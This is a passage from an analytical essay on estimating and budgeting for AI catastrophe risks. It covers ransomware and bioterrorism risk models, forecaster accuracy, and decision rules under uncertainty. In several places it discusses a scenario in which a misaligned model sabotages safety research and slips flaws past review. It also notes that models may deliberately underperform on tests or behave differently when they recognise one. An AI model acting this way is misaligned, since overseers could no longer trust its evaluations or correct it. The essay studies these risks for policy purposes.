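OpenAI did not blame the gap on its research tier, and it had already been monitoring the runs it considered most dangerous. Coverage may also have been limited because of the computing power required. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as running the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, so that it could strengthen its monitoring and research environments. If a company can postpone such expenses and delays by classifying a threat as a research topic, it has a reason to keep that classification.

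The objection applies less to Google's and Anthropic's versions. Google requires a risk assessment before release for a model that reaches one of its tracked levels, and Anthropic asks for at least a simple safety argument as soon as sabotage is plausible. OpenAI could fix the problem by giving every threat in the research tier a minimum level of protection and a review date. It has since moved some way towards minimum protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolated environments for models during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them. Such safeguards can protect against a threat in any tier.

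### False precision

Rough estimates may also bring back the problem the plausibility test was meant to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the sabotage scenario as a subject for research and still object when a guess about its probability determines a budget. Collecting more guesses won't necessarily help. If a hundred underwriters make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out, but if all of them have read the same alarming stories, their average will be too high. An agency that adds up their figures may publish a total that looks far more reliable than any of the guesses behind it.

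Verbal ratings avoid this but are too vague for readers to check whether a company has ranked its threats sensibly. A published range is better than a single number or a word, provided the people setting the budget use the whole range.

A rough estimate of a threat's probability is sometimes enough to decide whether to defend against it. Suppose sabotage would cost $100 billion, and a review process costing $5 million a year would halve its probability. The process pays for itself if the yearly probability of sabotage is above 1 in 10,000, the point at which halving it saves an expected $5 million a year. A developer who is confident that the probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 can approve the process without a more precise estimate.

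A range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, however, doesn't settle the question. A developer who picks a number in the middle and budgets as if it were known makes the mistake the critics fear. It would do better to pay for research that could narrow the range and, in the meantime, adopt any precaution that is worth its cost even at the low end. At 1 in a million, a precaution that halves the probability is worth up to $50,000 a year, which might pay for some extra code review but not for the full process.

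## Whether credible probabilities of AI catastrophes can be produced

Ranking threats by probability works only if someone can produce probability ranges narrow enough to act on. Most methods for producing them begin by splitting a threat into steps.

### Splitting a threat into steps

To multiply the chances of the steps in an attack, an analyst needs to know every step on the path to the harm and how likely each one is to succeed if the earlier ones have.

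*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this method to one version of the pathogen scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The table gives the central estimates. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for a hypothetical AI system that enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them write a satisfactory attack plan.

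| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would get past obstacles such as DNA screening and the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people each year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

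Without the AI system, about 20,000 of the biologists could carry out an attack (150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67). At 0.3 attempts per million people, they would make about 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 170 years. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.008 attempts a year. Righetti gives each of these attempts a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.15 percent. With the AI system, that probability rises to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

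The ranges around these figures are wide. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI system and from 0.15 to about 13 percent with it. The evidence is strongest for the number of potential attackers and the number of people epidemics kill, where Righetti could use historical records. It is weakest for whether known viruses could start an epidemic and how many people would try to start one.

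Righetti looked for comparable behaviour to estimate the number of attempts. Past plots with chemical and biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, and attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million people. Some experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed gave figures as high as 100, but Righetti suspects they misread the question. Public records may miss many plots. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, while some specialists believe more than ten people a year intend to use it.

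The model multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error about intent in every group makes the final probability ten times too high or too low. Part of the estimated effect of AI also comes from intent, because Righetti assumes that an easier attack would tempt more people and doubles the rate of attempts in the two less expert groups. Without that assumption, the central estimates would give a yearly probability of about 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent. Laboratory tests cannot show which figure is right.

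The steps are also related, like the stages in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. Someone who manages to make a virus is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than the average graduate to avoid the police. Several reviewers pointed this out to Righetti, who used judgment to raise the estimates for the later step.

### A ransomware model, input by input

A Bayesian network represents such dependencies as a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it influences. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes whose arrows point to it. When a new test result arrives, software recalculates the rest of the network.

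*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when a model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. These networks can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and engineers already use them for rare accidents such as ship collisions. But analysts have to keep revising the numbers and the structure as attackers change. Much of the data comes from security companies, which may overstate a threat to sell protection against it. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check the output against. With a precise probability, society would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

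*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such networks, built in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. One covers ransomware attacks, in which gangs of about ten people use malicious software to lock the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees until the companies pay. The model starts from a baseline in which AI gives the gangs no significant help.

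| Input | Central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on criminal groups, narrowed by assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A compromise between calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Varies by step; 20% to 90% for running malicious code | Security reports and judgment, step by step |
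| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Surveys of victims and data on payments |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | A survey of victims |

Estimating a single input, such as the number of gangs, can take a lot of judgment. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal partners of the main ransomware services, a figure they extrapolate largely from one service. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40 percent of those gangs attack companies of this size, and that 40 percent of that group both steal and lock the data. A survey suggests that 29 percent of attacks begin with a software flaw, so they end up with about ten gangs.

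For the chance of success, they multiply nine uncertain steps. An attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting into the network, a 50 percent chance of running malicious code there, a 70 percent chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on. Most of the steps are more likely than not to succeed, yet only about one attempt in sixteen gets through all of them. The yearly loss is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

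The number of gangs adds the most uncertainty to the loss estimate. Raising that number alone from 1 to 40 raises the estimated loss from about $10 million to $410 million, while varying the number of attempts across its range changes the loss from about $38 million to $256 million. A better count of gangs would therefore help but would not make the result precise. Murray and colleagues analysed all nine models and found that no single input accounted for most of the uncertainty.

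They could at least compare the result with the real world. If every ransomware criminal earned about as much as those in the model, victims would pay roughly $600 million a year worldwide. One firm estimated that they paid $813 million in 2024. Righetti has no similar check, because no terrorist has ever caused the kind of epidemic at issue.

Adding AI to the model widens the range of estimated losses. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five kinds of security expert and estimate how the AI systems of late 2025 would change each input. The most likely yearly loss hardly changed, at $103 million, but the 90 percent range ran from about $9 million to $1.75 billion. Nine human experts estimated inputs for the same model and expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight models have only the simulated experts' estimates. In two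 of the nine models, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the models are more useful for comparing risks.

### From test scores to risk

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked their experts to suppose that a model could solve a particular test problem and every easier one, and then to say how each input would change. If the experts are right, a developer can run the test on a new model and use the result to estimate the new risk. But the tests have to resemble the steps in the attack, and often they do not. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of ransom negotiation, so for that step they used a set of hacking puzzles that includes cryptography. They also had no data linking any test score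 to the success of real criminals, so they relied entirely on expert opinion for that link.

Errors in the tests can also affect every estimate at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, warns that if testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the risk models that rely on its scores will produce estimates that are too low. Averaging those estimates would not correct the error. This is especially serious for the sabotage scenario because the model may have a reason to hide what it can do.

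Biology provides a partial test of whether AI test scores predict risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

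The experts' own figures implied that the risk had now risen fivefold. Yet when the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, the median probability for a very similar event was again 0.3 percent. The groups and questions differed somewhat, so the two sets of forecasts do not necessarily contradict each other. Still, the second group evidently did not think that passing the test had made an epidemic five times as likely. Anyone who had based a safety policy on the earlier figures would have raised the alarm because of a link that other experts did not accept.

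### How accurate the forecasters have been

The second survey also asked for predictions about a real experiment. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the experiment, a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

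Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what share of novices would complete all three tasks. Their median forecasts were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the group with language models. The actual rates were 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. They could have made both mistakes by assuming that a model good enough to pass the test would also be good enough to help a novice do the lab work. We can infer little about newer models from the trial, but it shows that an experiment can replace one of the guesses in Righetti's table with a measurement. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, their median probability of an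 outbreak rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because they expected other obstacles to remain.

It is unclear whether to trust subject experts or trained forecasters more. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. But these differences were not statistically significant, and in the institute's earlier 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than subject experts did, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI advances that later happened, compared with 24.6 percent from subject experts, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting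 Research Institute*.

Forecasters who predict AI progress well may not predict catastrophe well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the tournament's questions about 2030 should help show whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over longer periods, and whether they hold different views on existential risk. Until those questions resolve, choosing the forecasters with the best short-term records is reasonable, but there isn't much evidence for it.

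Choosing the forecasters with the best records also does little to reduce the disagreement. Among all 77 forecasters in the laboratory study, the middle half gave probabilities of a major outbreak from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. The 15 who had predicted the trial best still ranged from 0.01 to about 0.7 percent. Forecasts of extinction from AI remained similarly far apart after the 2022 tournament.

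Organisers can narrow the range of estimates by letting people see each other's answers. Structured methods include this step. In the one Murray and colleagues used, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters agreed much more closely about outbreak risk after seeing both the trial results and each other's predictions, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Some of that agreement came from the new evidence, but some may have come from people moving towards the group, which would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

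Righetti's review has a similar weakness. Six experts and five superforecasters produced medians close to Righetti's estimates, but they had read a draft of those estimates first. They also disagreed so much on some inputs that one person's entire range lay above another's.

### Which steps anyone can measure

Developers can already measure how much a model helps a novice, as Active Site did, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. They can also measure how often safeguards fail. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models and assumed that criminals could use an AI system's full capabilities, since people were still finding ways around the protections on leading systems. They suggest also multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Investigators can test DNA suppliers by placing suspicious orders and counting how many the suppliers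 fill.

Other steps could be measured only through experiments that nobody should run. Testing whether a modified virus would spread among people, for example, would require letting it spread. Animal studies are a poor substitute, which is one reason Righetti relied on private conversations with experts to estimate the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

Intelligence agencies may know about more plots than the public does, and could narrow the range of estimates of intent among today's terrorists. But they cannot observe how many people will form the intention after a new AI model makes an attack easier. This matters because ability and intent compound each other's effect on expected deaths. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the share of science graduates who could make a virus is raised to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts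 is raised to one per million. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

The size of a loss is usually easier to estimate than its frequency. Carpenter and colleagues quote a question in which the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction, but did not ask how likely the attack was. The exercise is therefore good evidence that insurers can estimate losses from events that have never happened, but weaker evidence that they can estimate how often such events will occur.

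For the sabotage scenario, an analyst would need the probabilities that a model has goals that sabotaging safety research would serve, that it attempts the sabotage, that the sabotage gets past review, and that catastrophe follows. Anthropic has broken down the risk from misaligned models in a comparable way. Developers can measure the chance of getting past review by planting flaws in their own tools and counting how many the reviewers miss. This miss rate limits the probability of the whole scenario, because a series of necessary steps cannot be more likely than any one of them. If reviewers miss 1 flaw in 100, a single sabotage attempt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, regardless of the model's goals.

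That limit soon becomes useless if the model keeps trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. A capable model may also hide a flaw better than the testers did. A low miss rate gives no lower limit on the risk, which could be zero if the model has no harmful aims.

Nobody has a set of similar cases from which to estimate a future model's motives. Developers can test present models in staged situations, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its successor may have different aims. The methods used for ransomware do not help much here. Murray and colleagues note that they can estimate how much AI increases an existing crime, but that an attack nobody has yet made has a baseline of zero, which remains zero when multiplied by any increase. They say analysts would need another approach for entirely new threats.

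### Where a usable range exists

Usable probability ranges are most feasible for AI-assisted crime that is already common, such as ransomware and phishing. The present ranges are wide, but companies suffer new attacks every week, so analysts can compare their estimates with actual losses and correct them. Analysts can already use the models behind these estimates to suggest which defences deserve attention first. But these models cover the more ordinary cyber threats. Attacks on power grids are much rarer, and analysts can infer little from the number of ransomware gangs about how often a government would order such an attack.

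Estimates of deaths from an epidemic started by a lone attacker are precise enough for some decisions but not others. Righetti's reviewers estimated that an AI system with the abilities in the table would lead to 8,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million for this kind of calculation. Even at the low end, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of the deaths would save 55 lives a year, worth about $480 million, so a developer could justify a good biology filter without a narrower range. But the total yearly loss could be anywhere from about $5 billion to $2.2 trillion, which is far too wide a range to settle whether to stop developing such models. The calculation also applies only to a model that has those abilities, which a developer would have to test for first.

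Experts can roughly compare precautions against this threat too. In the institute's survey of biology experts, the median estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Both figures may be wrong, but the experts seem to expect these measures to remove most of the added risk.

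There is no usable probability range for sabotage by a model with its own aims, or for human extinction that might follow. Developers can measure and improve how well they catch planted flaws, but they would still have to rely on judgment about the model's motives and the later steps to catastrophe.

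## How to decide when no single probability is justified

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases where a probability range is too wide to show whether a defence is worth its cost. These rules often lead to the same decision about a single threat, but most of them don't help much in choosing among many threats.

Suppose a harm would cost $10 billion, and a defence that costs $5 million would remove 80 percent of the risk. A developer knows only that, without the defence, the probability of the harm is between one in a million and one in a hundred.

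Call the probability p. Without the defence, the expected loss is 10,000 × p. With it, the developer pays 5 units and keeps a fifth of the risk, so the expected loss is 5 + 2,000 × p. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p = 5 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.000625

The break-even probability is 1 in 1,600, which falls inside the range. The developer spends 5 units to prevent an expected loss of 0.008 units if the true probability is one in a million, or 80 units if it is one in a hundred.

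### Four rules for one choice

Under expected utility theory, the rational choice is the option with the best expected result, which here means the lowest expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of rational choice and lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. To apply the theory, the developer needs a single best guess for p.

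Reasonable-looking guesses can lead to opposite decisions. The midpoint of the range is about 0.005, where the expected loss is 50 units without the defence and 15 with it, so the developer would defend. But a developer who thinks in factors of ten might choose 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the low end and a hundredth of the high end. At that probability, the expected loss is 1 unit without the defence and 5.2 with it, so the developer would not defend.

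The second guess is easy to misuse. If the developer considers each factor of ten equally likely, the median probability is 1 in 10,000, but expected loss depends on the average, which is about 11 in 10,000 because the values near 1 in 100 are so much larger than the others. The expected loss is then about 11 units without the defence and 7 with it, so this developer should defend after all. But someone else could give most of the weight to the lowest values and reach the opposite answer, and the developer has no evidence to show who is right.

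Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, analyse a rule that doesn't require a best guess of the probability. The developer finds each option's highest expected loss across the range of probabilities, then picks the option where that loss is smallest. Both options have their highest expected loss at a probability of one in a hundred, where it is 100 units without the defence and 25 with it, so the rule favours defending.

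This differs from maximin in Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, which compares the worst *outcomes* and ignores their probabilities. Here the worst outcome is a loss of 10,000 units without the defence and 10,005 with it, since the defence can fail. Read literally, maximin would reject this defence and any other that costs money and sometimes fails to prevent the same harm.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimising regret instead. In this example, an option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best option. The greatest regret from not defending is 75 units, at a probability of one in a hundred. The greatest regret from defending is almost 5 units, at one in a million. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest, so this rule also favours defending.

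A more permissive rule lets the developer choose any option that minimizes expected loss at some probability in the range. The range includes probabilities below 1 in 1,600, where not defending is best, and probabilities above it, where defending is best, so the developer may do either.

| Rule | Not defending | Defending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess of 0.005 | Expected loss of 50 | Expected loss of 15 | Defend |
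| Single best guess of 0.0001 | Expected loss of 1 | Expected loss of 5.2 | Do not defend |
| Worst expected loss | 100 | 25 | Defend |
| Minimax regret | Greatest regret of 75 | Greatest regret of about 5 | Defend |
| Best at some probability in the range | Best below 0.000625 | Best above 0.000625 | Either |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour defending here because the defence costs so little. If it cost 50 units, the worst expected loss would be 70 with the defence and 100 without it, so the worst-case rule would still favour defending. Minimax regret would not, because an unnecessary defence would waste about 50 units, while going without a necessary one would add only 30 to the expected loss. For an equally effective defence against this threat, the worst-case rule favours defending if the cost is below 80 units, and minimax regret does if it is below about 40.

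The permissive rule excludes some choices. A defence costing 90 units would not pay for itself at any probability up to one in a hundred, so nobody could justify it. But the rule would be a weak basis for regulation, since a company that preferred to save the 5 units could always cite the low end of the range as justification.

### Why people treat a range differently

People often avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, even when a calculation using a best guess gives no reason to. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this point in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with a thought experiment about two urns. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw a ball of a chosen colour.

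Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from the known urn than red from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100 percent.

Ellsberg meant this example as a challenge to Savage's theory. Savage had shown that people whose choices obey certain axioms act as if they assigned a probability to every event, even without statistics. If everyone chose that way, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would make no difference to behaviour. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options have the same result in some event, the size of that result should not affect the choice between them.

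Another urn tests the principle directly. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, but prefer the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the same as the first except that both also pay $100 for yellow. Under the sure-thing principle, this addition should not change anyone's preference, but it reverses theirs.

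The worst-case rule explains why people choose the bet whose chance they know in each pair. The chance of winning on red is exactly one third, while the chance on black could be zero. The chance of winning on "black or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while the chance on "red or yellow" could be as low as one third.

Ellsberg had questioned people informally, not in a controlled experiment. Still, some of them were experts who had thought hard about the axioms, and many, including Savage himself, kept their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

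Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which axioms fit such behaviour. They weaken the usual independence axiom and add one called uncertainty aversion, under which hedging between two equally attractive bets is never worse than taking either one. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn may prefer to let a coin toss decide, because the coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

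Gilboa and Schmeidler's "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" proves that a person who satisfies its axioms chooses as if comparing options by their worst expected result over a set of probabilities. This shows that the worst-case rule is coherent, but it doesn't establish which probabilities a developer should include in the set, and that is usually the main disagreement about AI threats.

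The worst-case rule also ignores what the developer believes about the middle of the range. Ellsberg proposed a compromise that gives some weight to a best guess and the rest to the worst case, with more weight on the guess as confidence in it grows. For the developer whose best guess is 1 in 10,000, defending raises the expected loss by 4.2 units if the guess is used alone, but lowers it by 75 in the worst case. This developer should defend unless the best guess gets more than about 95 percent of the weight, so even a little doubt about the guess is enough to justify a defence that adds so little to the expected loss.

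### Objections to giving the worst case extra weight

A follower of Savage would say that this counts the bad possibilities twice. The best guess should already include them, weighted by how likely they are, so the developer should use it. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that they would bet pennies on such a guess but would want to know more when the stakes are high. That reply is reasonable if the guess would change from day to day, as Ellsberg suspected such guesses do, but less convincing if the developer has used all the available evidence and just dislikes the answer.

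Another problem with the worst-case rule is that people who use it may abandon their own plans. Suppose someone has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then learns whether the ball is yellow before making the bet final. If it is yellow, both bets win, so the choice makes no difference. If it is not, the choice is between red and black, and someone following the worst-case rule would prefer red because there may be no black balls. They would therefore switch to "red or yellow". Someone who foresaw this switch might pay to avoid free information.

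For AI threats, the most practical objection to the worst-case rule is that its result depends heavily on the highest probability in the range. If one expert persuades the developer to raise that probability from one in a hundred to one in ten, the maximum spending the rule supports rises from 80 units to 800, even if every other expert disagrees. Someone has to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include, and that decision can matter more than the choice of rule.

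The worst-case rule can also discourage precautions. In the example, the developer knows that the defence removes 80 percent of the risk. If the defence were new and might remove anywhere from none to 80 percent, the worst expected loss would be 105 units with it and 100 without it. The developer would then refuse to spend 5 units on something that could save 80. Ellsberg saw a general form of this problem in his compromise rule, which tends to favour familiar methods over innovations whose effects are hard to predict. Minimax regret still supports the uncertain defence, because buying it wastes at most 5 units if it proves unnecessary or useless, while going without it could add 75 units to the expected loss if it would have removed 80 percent of the risk.

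These objections show that "assume the worst" is an incomplete policy, but not that the developer should leave the original threat undefended. The case for defending against it is strongest when several rules support doing so and the defence takes few resources compared with the harm it might prevent.

### Two hundred threats and money for twenty

A developer usually faces more than one threat. Suppose there are 200 like the one above, each with the same range of probabilities and its own defence costing 5 units. Defending against all of them would cost 1,000 units, but the developer has only 100, enough for 20.

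All 200 threats pass a plausibility test, so the developer can't use the test to choose among the more than 10²⁷ possible sets of 20.

If every threat has the same probability range, the rules for imprecise probabilities don't identify which 20 to defend against either. Defending against any 20 reduces the worst-case total expected loss from 20,000 units to 18,500. Minimax regret also ranks every group of 20 equally. The permissive rule allows any group of 20, since those threats might be the likely ones, and it also allows the developer to defend against none.

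The developer loses a lot by choosing at random. Suppose 20 of the threats have a probability of one in a hundred and the other 180 have a probability of one in a million. Twenty defences chosen at random will cover two of the likelier threats on average and prevent an expected loss of about 160 units. For the same money, defences against the 20 likelier threats would prevent 1,600. Even spending half the budget on research that identified those threats would be worthwhile, because the ten defences the developer could still afford would prevent 800 units.

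To make this choice, the developer needs to know only which threats are more likely, not how likely each one is. For example, two attacks might need the same kind of expert, with nobody knowing how many such experts would try either one. If both attract the same number of attempts, but each attempt at the first is ten times as likely to succeed as an attempt at the second, then the first threat is about ten times as likely, because the unknown number of attempts cancels out. The developer can therefore have good grounds for ranking the threats even if it can only give a very wide range for each probability.

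If the threats differ in other ways, the developer can rank them by the expected loss that each unit of spending prevents:

(share of risk removed × p × L) / cost of the defence

L is again the size of the loss. When the probabilities are unknown, the developer can sometimes rank threats by the other terms. A defence that costs 5 units and works against three threats is clearly better than one that costs the same and works equally well against only one of them. But the developer can't rank threats by cost and severity if these are similar across threats and the probabilities may differ by a factor of 10,000. The calculation also assumes that attackers won't switch to an undefended route.

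### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

When a developer ranks threats by expected loss, a threat that would do enough harm can outrank all the others, however unlikely it is. If the harm in the example were a billion times larger, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 1.6 trillion. Even the lowest estimate in the range would then be above break-even, so the developer should buy the defence.

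In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with more the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to keep such a big promise.

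The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will deliver whatever he promises. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. The expected gain is about 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

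Pascal's first defence was good, because larger promises are often less believable. He loses when he accepts a fixed probability for any promise, whatever its size, because the mugger can then raise the reward without making it less probable. An analyst makes the same mistake by estimating the chance of "an AI catastrophe" once and then applying that estimate to catastrophes with ever larger death tolls.

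A plausibility test would reject this mugger because the threat relies on magic, so no causal path to the harm fits existing knowledge. The test is less effective against a version in Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, where a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike. Some people can start a nuclear war, so each step is possible, and the threat is absurd only because this stranger is so unlikely to be one of them. If that chance is one in a billion and several billion lives are at stake, the expected loss is still several deaths. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes a stronger case by drawing on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

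These stories are a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on a minute probability and an almost unlimited harm, but they don't justify dismissing a threat whose probability might be as high as one in a hundred. People reasonably insure their homes against fire, even though the chance of one in any given year is lower than that.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

One way to resist the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating them as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, maximising expected utility will sometimes needlessly give people a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, also argues that a rational person need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability.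 The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in a letter of 1714.

Risk managers use a similar practice. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to need attention, and they analyse only the risks above a chosen threshold. Some use the same threshold for every decision, while others base it on risks that people already accept in daily life. Critics call both methods arbitrary. Martin Smith thinks a theory of choice could survive this objection by letting each person set the threshold, but he finds other problems that are harder to avoid.

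A probability cutoff for ignoring risks can give different answers depending on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. In one example, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall. Drilling has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos dust and the same chance of releasing brown asbestos dust, which is equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner may ignore each risk taken separately. But the chance of releasing either kind is 1 in 10,000, which is above the cutoff, so the homeowner must not ignore it.

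The developer with 200 threats could make a much larger mistake of this kind. If the threats were independent, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and the cutoff were 1 in 1,000, the developer would ignore all of them. Yet the chance that at least one would happen is about 9.5 percent. An analyst who wanted to keep a danger off the list could describe it as many separate scenarios.

Martin Smith also objects that some small risks seem wrong to ignore. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a slight chance of killing someone on the way, but they would not enter a stranger in a lottery with the same chance of death to get them. He suggests judging a risk by how *abnormal* the bad outcome would be. A death on the drive would need something to go badly wrong, such as brake failure, but drawing the fatal ticket is as normal as drawing any other.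 This test doesn't require a probability, but it requires knowing what normally happens, which is difficult with a new kind of AI system.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why it is hard to find a good rule for small probabilities. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and lower the chance of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

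Each exchange looks like an improvement, but making all of them is disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. Under a *reckless* theory, one should give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a *timid* theory, one should sometimes turn down a slightly greater risk no matter how much there is to gain. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

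People who use a probability cutoff avoid recklessness by being timid. The simplest version fails when outcomes are divided too finely, and Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes instead of individual outcomes. But the rule still changes abruptly at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, a developer would rather accept a risk of human extinction just below that figure than a risk of one death just above it. Beckstead and Thomas do not consider such a view tenable.

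The cutoff doesn't stop every long shot. A mugger who can raise Pascal's estimate to slightly above 1 in 100,000 can still persuade him by promising enough. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the cutoff leads either to similarly extreme verdicts or to circular preferences. This does little to support unlimited expected value, since Beckstead and Thomas also find serious problems with recklessness, including conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

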